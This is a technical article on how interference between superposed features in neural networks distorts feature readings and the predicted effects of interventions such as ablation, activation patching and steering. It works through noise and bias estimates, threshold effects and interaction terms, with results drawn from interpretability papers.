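# How interference between superposed features distorts predictions of their effects

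## Estimating how far other features distort a reading

Neural networks represent properties of their input, such as the language of a text or the mention of a city. Researchers call these properties features and model each one as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, together with a strength. A feature is active when its strength is above zero. A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, a scheme called superposition. The overlap of two features is the dot product of their directions, each scaled to length 1. When directions overlap, an active feature adds to or subtracts from the apparent strength of the others, and this distortion is called interference.

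Interference matters to anyone who measures a feature on a clean prompt, a short text in which that feature is active and little else is, and then predicts its effect on the output in a crowded context, where many other features are active. Both the feature's measured strength, or reading, and its effect may be different there.

A short calculation gives the size of the distortion in a reading. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has an activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Take the activation vector h at one token position and suppose that it is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

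h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each direction w has length 1, and an inactive feature has strength 0 and drops out of the sum. A researcher who wants the strength of feature i usually projects h onto wᵢ, which means taking the dot product of the two. The dot product of wᵢ with itself is 1, so the result is

reading of i = aᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where j runs over the other active features. The first part is the true strength. The sum is the interference, and each term in it is the strength of some other feature times its overlap with feature i. On a clean prompt, where little besides feature i is active, the sum has few terms and the reading comes out close to aᵢ. In a crowded context it may have hundreds.

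The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes interference in the same way and stresses that the resulting error depends on the decoder, the procedure that recovers feature strengths from the activation vector. For example, when two sparse features share a single dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a nonlinear decoder that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly once the features are rare enough. A projection is a linear decoder, so the formula above gives the error in the researcher's measurement. Later layers of the network are nonlinear and may be less affected by the same overlaps.

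### Noise from random overlaps

Nobody has the full list of feature directions for a large model, so for a first estimate we can treat them as random, each equally likely to point anywhere in m dimensions. If we rotate the space so that wᵢ lies along the first axis, the overlap of wᵢ with another direction is that direction's first coordinate. The squares of the direction's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/m. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/m.

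Because the variances of independent terms add, k other features active at unit strength produce interference with variance k/m and standard deviation √(k/m). For m = 4,096, the width of many language models with around seven billion parameters, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.11 with 50 other active features and 0.31 with 400. Eight times as many features produce a little less than three times the interference because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

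Assuming that every feature has unit strength is a simplification. When strengths differ, the variance is the sum of their squares divided by m, so a few strong features can contribute more than many weak ones. One feature at strength 10 adds as much variance as a hundred features at strength 1. Estimating k by counting active features, without considering their strengths, can easily make the noise estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

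Once training has fixed the feature directions, the same prompt produces the same interference every time. The interference is random "noise" only to an observer who does not know which features will be active or how their directions are arranged. Averaging over prompts that activate different sets of features reduces it, but repeating the measurement on one prompt does not.

Training has little room to beat chance by spreading the directions apart when features far outnumber dimensions. The Welch bound sets the minimum mean squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions at (n − m) / (m(n − 1)). For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 96% of the random value, so reaching it would lower the noise by about 2%. For 10,000 features, the reduction would be about 23%.

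Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, build this floor into a formula for what they call crosstalk noise. They work in a version of the 2022 toy model of superposition, a small network that squeezes many features through a narrow layer and then tries to restore them. For a feature that the network represents at all, they take the noise to be Gaussian with mean 0 and

variance = E (v̄² + σ²) (r − m) / (m (r − 1))

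Here E is the number of active features among the r features that the network represents, v̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an active feature's strength, and m is the width. When all strengths equal 1 and r is much larger than m, the expression reduces to k/m. Spreading the strengths evenly between 0 and 2, their usual setting, raises the standard deviation at 50 active features from 0.11 to 0.13.

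The formula holds under strong assumptions: all represented directions have the same length, and their overlaps reach the Welch floor. The noise is also assumed to be independent of the strengths and to have the same distribution whichever feature one reads (physicists call this a mean-field approximation). The further assumption that the noise is Gaussian is reasonable mainly when many terms contribute to the sum.

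Guo and colleagues checked several of these points in models constrained to give all directions equal length. With 10,000 features, ten of them active on average, the variance of the trained overlaps did reach the floor. The noise they reconstructed from those overlaps closely followed the Gaussian curve at small widths, but at larger widths it became lopsided, with a thinner tail on the positive side. They argue that training cannot push the variance below the floor and so can only improve the shape, and that only positive interference on an inactive feature leaks through the ReLU. The lopsidedness depends roughly on the ratio of dimensions to features and vanishes as that ratio goes to zero, so a language model with far more features than dimensions should show little of it. Where it does occur, the Gaussian formula overstates how often an absent feature seems to be present.

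Equal treatment of all features is probably the assumption that fits language worst, since some features occur far more often than others. Guo and colleagues therefore give each feature a leverage score, roughly the number of dimensions it occupies. The scores add up to m, and a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to about one divided by its score. A feature with half the average score thus receives twice the average variance, and its reading is about 1.4 times as noisy. In their analysis, frequent features occupy more dimensions than rare ones, although they regard the calculation as a guide to trends rather than exact values. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, had already found a similar pattern in trained toy models, where features with long vectors, mostly the frequent ones, had squared overlaps near the Welch floor and the rest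 had larger overlaps on average. Researchers often want to read rare features, for which √(k/m) is likely to be too low.

### Bias from a small average overlap

If the k features active alongside feature i overlap with it by a nonzero average c, they add a bias of kc to its reading. This bias grows in proportion to k, while the noise from random overlaps grows only with the square root of k because those overlaps partly cancel.

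Suppose c = 0.001, about one-sixteenth of a typical random overlap at m = 4,096 and too small to notice in any single pair of features. With 50 other active features, the bias is 0.05, less than half the noise. With 400, it is 0.40, well above the noise of 0.31. The two are equal when kc = √(k/m), so the bias exceeds the noise once k passes 1/(mc²), which is about 244 features, or 61 if c were 0.002. At k = 400, the bias and noise together give a typical total error of about 0.51, half the strength of a feature active at strength 1.

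The relevant c is an average over the features that are active together with feature i, weighted by their strengths. It can be very different from the average over all pairs of features in the model. Guo and colleagues measured the average over all pairs in their equal-length models and found −1/(n − 1), the lowest value geometrically possible. For 10,000 features this is −0.0001, which would shift a reading by only −0.04 even with 400 active features. But the features in their experiments fire independently, so those active with any given feature are a random sample of all the others. In real text, a passage about tax law activates many features that regularly occur together. If these have slightly aligned directions, c is positive for that passage, whatever the average over all pairs is.

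Estimating c directly takes a lot of data. Individual overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.016, so distinguishing an average of 0.001 from zero by two standard errors requires about 1,000 features that are active together with feature i. The researcher also has to take the directions from a sparse dictionary, a learned and imperfect list of the model's features, whose errors add to the uncertainty. An alternative is to average the readings of feature i over contexts where many other features are active but feature i is absent. Its true strength there is zero, so the average reading is the bias. The drawback is that the other features active in these contexts may differ from those active alongside feature i.

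### Why features that occur together may share directions

The sign of c depends on what training does with features that tend to be active at the same time. On one argument, training should keep them apart. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference, which can be illustrated with two on-or-off features, A and B, that have an overlap of 0.3. In alternating interference, only B is active, so A reads 0.3 when it should read 0, and the network has to treat A as absent. In simultaneous interference, both are active, so A reads 1.3 when it should read 1, and the network has to treat A as present but not at extra strength.

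The nonlinear functions in a transformer handle alternating interference well, since they only have to separate a high value from a low one. Simultaneous interference requires the network to treat 1 and 1.3 as the same while still rejecting 0.3, which Gurnee and colleagues argue is much harder for the usual functions. Simultaneous interference is also much rarer. For independent features that are each active with probability p, alternating interference occurs in proportion to p and simultaneous interference in proportion to p². At p = 0.01, exactly one of the two is active on about 2% of inputs and both are active on 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, so for rare, unrelated features the harm from simultaneous interference is nearly negligible by comparison. This does not hold for correlated features. Gurnee and colleagues report that training in toy models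 seems to produce overlap between features that exclude each other but not between features that occur together.

They also give an example from real language models, the open Pythia family, where three neurons in one layer all respond to the phrase "social security" and each also responds to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations they observed. Two different phrases cannot end at the same token, so this interference is purely alternating, and the example is little evidence of how a model treats features that are active together. If the general argument is right, though, a feature overlaps mostly with features that are absent when it is present, and a crowded natural context distorts readings less than √(k/m) suggests. Graded features, such as the height of an object, are harder to read even under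 alternating interference, because a weak true signal can look just like leakage from a strong neighbour.

By contrast, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of text statistics, argues that when features are correlated, interference can be constructive, meaning that it moves the reading of an active feature toward the correct value. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into m dimensions and restores it without nonlinearity. The best such network keeps the m combinations of features that vary most in the data. If the data vary in only m independent ways, the network restores the input perfectly, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) times its true strength, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. Because directions here are shorter than 1, a feature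 supplies only part of its own reading, and the features that usually accompany it supply the rest.

In this linear case, the squared lengths of all directions add up to m, so with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the average feature contributes only a tenth of its own reading. If every feature instead has a direction of length about 1 and a ReLU filters out the interference, the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. Sharing by correlation therefore requires much smaller weights overall, and Prieto and colleagues conclude that it should be common where the network is narrow or where training includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

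Their simplest experiment uses twelve features whose correlations form a ring, so that each one occurs most often with its neighbours. They trained autoencoders with a ReLU at different widths. Below six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, with neighbours overlapping positively, as a linear network would. From six dimensions on, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. As the width approached twelve, the directions became orthogonal and the ring disappeared. Both lines of argument can thus describe the same kind of network at different widths, which partly reconciles them.

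They then took blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in each block. They trained an autoencoder with far fewer than 10,000 dimensions to reconstruct this list. The true features are known in this set-up, which is never the case inside a language model. The autoencoder's representations of the twelve months formed a circle, and "December" contributed to the reconstructed value of "Christmas" when both words were present. When all the months appeared together, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled, so the autoencoder did not wrongly mark "Christmas" as present.

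The clearest case concerns words related to the Beatles. When Prieto and colleagues fed in one such word alone, the network restored almost none of it, with R² (the share of variance that the restored values explain) near zero. In real text blocks, the same words reached R² above 0.5. The network restored "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. A ReLU and a negative offset held the restored value down in similar contexts where the word did not appear.

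The isolated measurement was misleading here, and the other features supplied most of the signal. This is uncomfortable for anyone who works from clean prompts, because the usual worry is that other features distort the measurement. An analyst who concluded from the isolated test that the network barely represents the word would have been wrong about how it behaves on ordinary text.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because an unordered list of words is a much poorer input than a sentence and an autoencoder has no attention layers. Prieto and colleagues also say they cannot fully explain when constructive interference dominates and when filtering does. In a single 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words to their threshold, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinearity. A single value of c for a whole model is therefore unlikely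 to be useful, and c has to be estimated for the feature and type of context in question.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental when a network saves space by reusing the same dimensions for features that almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. The days of the week may instead share a small subspace because their order and cycle are useful information, which makes their interference structural. If the seven days lay evenly around a circle, neighbouring days would have an overlap of 0.62, about forty times a typical random overlap at m = 4,096, and a text that mentioned only Tuesday would yield a strong reading for Monday. Subtracting that reading as noise would remove part of what the network represents about the calendar.

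Ivanov and colleagues give a worked example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. If rock and paper are both active at strength 1, the reading for rock is 0.5, because their overlap is −0.5. An active coin feature does not change the reading for rock. To find such groups without knowing them in advance, they multiply the matrix of feature directions by its transpose and find the eigenspaces of the result, which are mutually orthogonal. Parts of features that lie in different eigenspaces cannot interfere. They prove that in the toy model, once the available dimensions fill up, each feature ends up in a single eigenspace. The method applies to any weight matrix, but a language model may not divide as neatly as the toy model does.

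When features are grouped, the noise on a reading can depend more on which features are active than on how many. Suppose that 4,096 dimensions were split into 64 separate blocks of 64, with random directions within each block. If 50 active features were spread at random over the blocks, the average noise would be the same as before. But a passage on one topic might activate 20 features in feature i's block. The noise on feature i's reading would then be √(20/64), or 0.56 instead of 0.11.

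### Crowding across positions

The calculation so far covers one token position. In a transformer, attention heads compare the current position with earlier ones and draw information mainly from those with the highest scores, so a single false reading in a long context can be enough to attract attention. The quantity to estimate is therefore the largest of many noisy readings.

For n readings that each have Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of the largest is at most s√(2 ln n). For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest reading is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each reading, and that sum has an average of n·exp(t²s²/2). Because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, the exponential of t times the average largest reading is also at most n·exp(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by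 t shows that the average largest reading is at most (ln n)/t + ts²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n).

With 50 other active features at each position, s is 0.11, and the bound is 0.41 for 1,000 tokens and 0.53 for 100,000. Making the context a hundred times as long therefore adds only 0.12 to the bound. Adding active features at each position raises it much more, as the table below shows for m = 4,096 and unit strengths. These bounds leave out the bias, which would have to be added.

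| Other active features per position | Noise | Bias if c = 0.001 | Bound on the largest of 1,000 readings | Bound on the largest of 100,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 244 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.50 |

Without interference, an active feature of unit strength would produce a reading of 1. With 400 other features active, the bound already exceeds 1 at 1,000 tokens, so the estimate no longer rules out that some position without the feature reads higher than the position that has it. With 50 other features active, the estimate does rule this out on average, even over 100,000 tokens. Context length would have a larger effect if longer contexts also activated more features at each position, and only measurement can settle whether they do.

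The bound does not require the readings to be independent, which matters because neighbouring tokens share much of their content. But it is an upper limit. For 1,000 independent Gaussian readings with s = 0.11, the largest is about 0.36 on average. Correlation between positions tends to lower this average further, as would the thin positive tail that Guo and colleagues found in some of their models.

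The opposite departure from the Gaussian shape is more dangerous. Suppose that feature i has one close neighbour with an overlap of 0.5, and that this neighbour is active at one token in 10,000. The neighbour hardly affects the standard deviation, and it has only a roughly 10% chance of appearing in a context of 1,000 tokens, so a few short tests would probably miss it. In 100,000 tokens it is almost certain to appear, and each appearance at unit strength produces a false reading of about 0.5, even without random noise. It is therefore useful to supplement the formula with a list of the feature's closest neighbours and their frequencies.

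The same bound applies when a researcher scans 100,000 features of a sparse dictionary at one position and picks the highest reading, because that reading is also the largest of many noisy values. If none of these features is active and the noise is 0.11, the highest reading could still average as much as 0.53.

### Width

The noise is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times the width. With 400 other features active, it is 0.63 at 1,024 dimensions, 0.31 at 4,096 and 0.16 at 16,384. The bias shrinks only if c does. Prieto and colleagues found that alignment faded as the network became wider, but at different widths for different groups of features. The months were already orthogonal at a width where Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly pattern.

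These comparisons hold k fixed, but k may change in a wider network, which has room to represent features that a narrower one drops. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, a network below a certain critical width leaves some features out, even when all features are equally frequent. The critical width grows roughly as E ln(n/E), with E active features out of n. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives about 265 dimensions, and their trained networks represented all features from about 350 dimensions up. Above the critical width, the total error falls as 1/m and rises roughly with the square of the number of active features, because each additional active feature adds noise to all readings and is itself one more strength to estimate. Liu and colleagues had earlier found error growing in proportion to the number of active features, but under rather different conditions, with only 1,000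 features, very unequal frequencies and few features active at a time.

Liu and colleagues made the main attempt to connect interference and width in language models. They began with the toy model and used weight decay to control how strongly it relied on superposition. With little superposition, the loss came from features the network left out, and how it changed with width depended on how frequent those features were. With strong superposition, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m for several different frequency distributions, as long as the frequencies were not too unequal. They explain this by the squared overlaps, which fell in the same proportion.

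They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the language-model head, the matrix that converts the final activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and treated each row as a feature direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They also fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m raised to a power, which they estimated at 0.91 ± 0.04. On that fit, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, compared with 50% if that part were exactly proportional to 1/m.

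The first of these results is direct evidence that overlaps between features in real models shrink with width about as fast as overlaps between random directions. But the features it concerns are output tokens, whose directions can be looked up in the weights and whose number is fixed by the vocabulary. Researchers usually want to read features in middle layers, where the directions and their number are unknown and correlated features may be arranged quite differently.

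The loss result is weaker evidence. Interference would produce a good fit with a power near 1, but other mechanisms could too. Liu and colleagues mention earlier theories that arrive at 1/m by averaging over many noisy parts of a network, although they consider these less relevant to language models. Wider models in these families also have more layers, so part of the improvement must come from the additional processing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth happens to fall at a similar rate, which would preserve the overall pattern, but they do not know its actual form. They also acknowledge that they have not solved the toy model rigorously. For the language models, they could only compare existing families, rather than vary superposition at constant width and see the loss respond, as they did in the toy model.

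The fit also contains no information about k. It averages over ordinary evaluation text, however many features that text activates, and doesn't give the error for a particular feature in a particular context. Moving from a model with 2,048 dimensions to one with 4,096 should reduce the noise by a factor of about 1.4 if the number and strength of active features stay the same, which has to be checked in both models.

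## Working out when a distorted reading changes the effect

A feature's effect is the difference between the output with the feature and the output without it. Interference that raises both outputs by the same amount cancels out, so a reading can be badly wrong even when the effect is exactly the same as on a prompt without interference. Whether the interference cancels out depends on how the rest of the network responds to the activation vector.

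### When everything downstream is linear

Suppose that the output is a linear function of the activation vector, y = c + u · h, with a fixed number c and a fixed vector u. Writing h as a sum of features gives

y = c + aᵢ (u · wᵢ) + Σⱼ aⱼ (u · wⱼ)

Removing feature i deletes the middle term and changes the output by −aᵢ (u · wᵢ), whichever other features are active. The other features contribute only to the last sum, which doesn't change. If u equals wᵢ, feature i has strength 1, and the interference is 0.4, then the output falls from 1.4 to 0.4 (leaving out c). On a clean prompt it falls from 1 to 0, so the effect is 1 in both cases.

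A distorted reading causes an error only when the researcher uses it as the feature's strength. Suppose a clean prompt has shown that one unit of the feature adds 2 to a token's logit, the score a model gives the token before converting scores to probabilities. In the crowded context, the feature's true strength is 1 but the reading is 1.4. The researcher therefore predicts that removing the feature will lower the logit by 2.8, when it will actually lower it by 2. A correct estimate of the strength would eliminate this error.

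Experiments can hide this error. A common way to remove a feature is to subtract the whole reading along its direction, so that the projection becomes zero. In the example, this subtracts 1.4 units instead of 1, and the logit falls by 2.8, as predicted, but 0.8 of that drop comes from other features.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, compare a linear readout of this kind with an ideal model whose features do not overlap. When an intervention adds δ to feature j, their bound on the mismatch between the two models has two parts. The first comes from the features that were already active. The second comes from spillover, since adding δ to feature j also changes the reading of every other feature by δ times its overlap with j. If K features are active with independent strengths of mean 0 and variance σ², the ratio of the first part to the second is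 Kσ² to δ². With 50 active features, σ² = 1 and δ = 1, the first part makes up 98% of the bound.

This bound applies to the outputs after the intervention, not to the change the intervention causes. The background part was present before the intervention, so it cancels out of the change in the logits. Spillover remains, but it depends only on δ and the overlaps, so the effect on a clean prompt already includes all of it.

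The cancellation does not carry over to probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the logits. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measures the change in output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. With all other logits fixed, it takes a token from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Interference that only shifts the starting level can therefore greatly change an effect measured in probabilities. Predictions are safer on the scale of the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer this scale, because most patching effects add up on it.

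### What a threshold changes

Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(input − 0.5), which is zero until the input passes 0.5 and then increases by the same amount as the input. Feature i supplies 0.6 of the input, and interference supplies the rest.

| Interference | Output with the feature | Output without it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (clean prompt) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
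| +0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| +0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the interference is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3, it averages zero, but the mean effect is 0.2, twice the effect on the clean prompt. The mean also predicts individual cases poorly, because the effect in each case is either 0 or 0.4.

With the Gaussian noise estimated earlier for a width of 4,096, the same unit gives a mean effect of 0.11 (standard deviation 0.09) when 50 other features are active and 0.17 (standard deviation 0.20) when 400 are. With 400 others active, removing the feature has no effect 37% of the time and an effect of at least 0.4, four times the clean value, 17% of the time. Adding the bias of 0.40 from an average overlap of 0.001 would raise the mean effect to 0.43.

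These large errors arise because the feature barely clears the threshold by itself. If it supplied 2 instead of 0.6, removing it would lower the unit's output by 1.5 on the clean prompt and by 1.2 or 1.8 with interference of −0.3 or +0.3. Those effects differ from the clean one by 20%, and the mean would still be 1.5. If other inputs already held the unit's input at 1, removing the original 0.6 would lower the output by 0.6 in all three cases, because the unit would stay above its threshold throughout and behave like a linear one.

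For a smooth unit f we can state this more generally. Let a be the input from the feature and x the interference, with mean b and standard deviation s, and let f include whatever else the unit receives on the clean prompt. The effect is f(a + x) − f(x). When the interference is small, expanding both terms around x = 0 gives

change in the mean effect ≈ b [f′(a) − f′(0)] + ½ s² [f″(a) − f″(0)]

spread of the effect ≈ s |f′(a) − f′(0)|

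Here f′ is the slope and f″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The spread depends on whether the unit responds more steeply with the feature than without it. A bias changes the mean effect through the same difference in slope. Noise changes the mean effect only if the curvature differs with and without the feature, and the change is proportional to s². Small noise therefore makes individual predictions unreliable well before it distorts an average over many contexts.

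Measuring the slope in the crowded context avoids some of this error. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the predicted and actual effects of removing single features of a sparse dictionary. Predictions from gradients, which use the local slope of the output, had the right sign far more often than predictions from probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. But a gradient gives the slope at only one of the two end points. In the threshold example with the feature present and no interference, the slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that removal will lower the output by 0.6, when it actually lowers it by 0.1.

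### One activation change, two backgrounds

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of how an effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The paper covers activation patching of attention heads and MLPs (a transformer's feed-forward layers), not of single features, but the algebra applies to any part of the activations.

Take an original prompt a and an altered prompt a′, and let M be the component under study. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of the two ordinary runs. There are also two mixed runs. Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the altered prompt when M has its value from the original prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the original prompt when M has its value from the altered one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define

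pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

interaction: INT = NIE − PIE

The PIE and NIE both measure the effect of changing M from M(a′) to M(a). For the PIE, everything that bypasses M comes from the altered prompt, while for the NIE it comes from the original. INT is the resulting difference between the two.

In the threshold example, let M be the feature's input of 0.6, and suppose the original prompt also brings interference of +0.3, while the altered prompt has neither. Then the PIE is 0.1, the NIE is 0.4 and INT is 0.3. If the interference is −0.3 instead, the PIE is still 0.1, but the NIE is 0 and INT is −0.1. A researcher who measures the effect on a clean prompt and applies it to a crowded one is in effect using a PIE to predict an NIE, and INT is the error. To study crowding alone, the researcher would keep the change in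 the feature fixed and take only the background from the crowded text.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for a smooth network

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

The vector δ_M is the change in what M adds to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and δ_B is the change in everything else in the stream at that point. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, so it measures how the output's sensitivity to one direction changes as the stream moves in another. The bar denotes an average over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the stream in the four runs.

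To prove this, let g(s, t) be the output when the stream starts from the altered prompt and moves a fraction s of the way along δ_M and a fraction t along δ_B. The PIE is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0) and the NIE is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1). Each is an integral over s of the slope of g in the s direction. The NIE minus the PIE is the integral of the change in that slope as t goes from 0 to 1, which is a double integral of the mixed second derivative. By the chain rule, the mixed derivative at each point is δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, and averaging it over the parallelogram gives the result.

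INT is zero if M does not change, if the background does not change, or if the output is the sum of one function of the movement along δ_M and another of the movement along δ_B, as in a linear network. Otherwise, the size of INT is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the largest curvature on the parallelogram. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but the definition of INT still applies, and slightly smoothing the kink makes the formula apply too. In the example with +0.3, the average curvature is 1.67, so INT is 0.6 × 1.67 × 0.3 = 0.3.

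To see where superposition enters, consider an output that depends on the stream through one unit, f(u · z), where z is the stream and u is the direction that the unit reads. The formula becomes

INT = (average f″) × (u · δ_M) × (u · δ_B)

Suppose the unit reads the direction of feature i, so u = wᵢ, and the crowded context adds other features to the stream. Then u · δ_M is the strength of feature i, and u · δ_B is the interference Σⱼ aⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) from the formula for the reading. So the error in the predicted effect is the product of the feature's strength, the interference and the average curvature between the two situations. If the directions were orthogonal, this unit would produce no error, however curved its response.

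### How much effects vary with the background

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the ranking of components by NIE with the ranking by PIE for several tasks and models. The rank correlation was highest for subject–verb agreement, at 0.996, and fell as low as 0.10 elsewhere. For some tasks the background hardly affects which components appear important, while for others the ranking in one background barely predicts the ranking in the other. Even with a correlation of 0.996, the sizes of the effects could differ between backgrounds, because rank correlation only compares their order.

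They examined one task in detail using GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task is to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name that appears only once. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the altered prompt in each pair had three different names, so no name was repeated. The table gives the average effects of five heads, labelled by layer and number, on the logit difference between the right and the wrong name.

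| Head | Role in the task | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | copies the correct name | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | helps to rule out the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | favours the wrong name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

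L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads. Inserting its original output into the altered run adds more than 2.5 logits in favour of the right name, but replacing that output in the original run removes only 0.3. A prediction based on the altered run would therefore be almost nine times too high for the original run. For L9H6, the prediction would even have the wrong sign, because the head helps in the altered run and hurts in the original one. L8H6 ranks 133rd by PIE but first by NIE.

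These averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but the uncertainty for a single prompt is much greater. In 22 of the 26 heads that earlier work had assigned to the mechanism, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

The choice of altered prompt also matters. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched to symmetric token replacement, INT almost vanished and the two rankings nearly matched. A low INT for one pair of prompts therefore does not mean that the component has a stable effect in general, because the chosen background may have changed little that was relevant.

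Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) provide direct evidence on features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse dictionary, removed random subsets of them and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They then fitted an additive model, which gives each feature one fixed effect and sums the effects. If the downstream computation is linear, the additive model leaves no variance unexplained. The median share of unexplained variance over prompts was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often small. In the 18 main settings, the additive model predicted the order of unseen subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978.

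A single prediction can be far off even when an additive model leaves little of the variance unexplained. For example, if two features each have an effect of 0.75 when the other is absent and 1.25 when it is present, INT is 0.5. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, the additive model still explains 97% of the variance. But a researcher who measures one feature's effect with the other absent, and assumes it stays the same when the other is present, will make a prediction that is 40% too low.

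Interactions were much larger for steering, in which a researcher adds chosen directions to the activations. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Adding up the individual effects left an estimated 64% of the variance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%, so a good part of the response depended on combinations of three or more directions. A steering direction's effect when used alone can be a poor guide to its effect when combined with others.

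The size of the change also matters, as the formula for INT suggests. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings. With constant curvature, halving all changes halves the individual effects but reduces the interactions to a quarter. The effects of small interventions are therefore easier to predict, but they don't show how the model will respond to a large one.

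### Large interactions without superposition

A large INT can occur without interference. If a unit is meant to combine two features, its reading direction u points partly along both. In the single-unit formula, u · δ_B is then large whenever the second feature appears, even if the two features are exactly orthogonal. The unit's curvature turns this into an interaction, which is the intended computation.

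Logical gates are the simplest case. Suppose a component outputs 1 only if A and B are both present. Adding A to a background without B does nothing, so its PIE is 0, while removing A when B is present lowers the output by 1, so its NIE is 1 and INT is +1. If the component instead outputs 1 when at least one is present, the PIE is 1, the NIE is 0 and INT is −1. Neither case requires any directions to overlap. Heimersheim and Nanda use these gates to explain why patching from one prompt to another can give a different result from patching the other way. In their made-up example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words predicts "Prize", so restoring only one word's contribution does not restore the prediction.

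Backup copies in trained networks behave much like the second gate. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first worked out the name task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. When they disabled all the main heads that copy the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Each main head can therefore have a small effect when the others are present and a much larger one when they are absent. A researcher who saw only those two effects could easily blame interference for the difference.

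Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation on ordinary text. They replaced the output of single attention heads and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this compensation varied greatly from token to token, and for some heads the direct contribution barely predicted the final change. They attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales the activation vector.

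Repair alone does not create an interaction. If a later layer always cancelled 70% of a head's contribution linearly, the same 30% would remain in every context, and a measurement on a clean prompt would be correct. The effect is hard to predict because the fraction cancelled varies between tokens, and this variation can arise whether or not features share dimensions.

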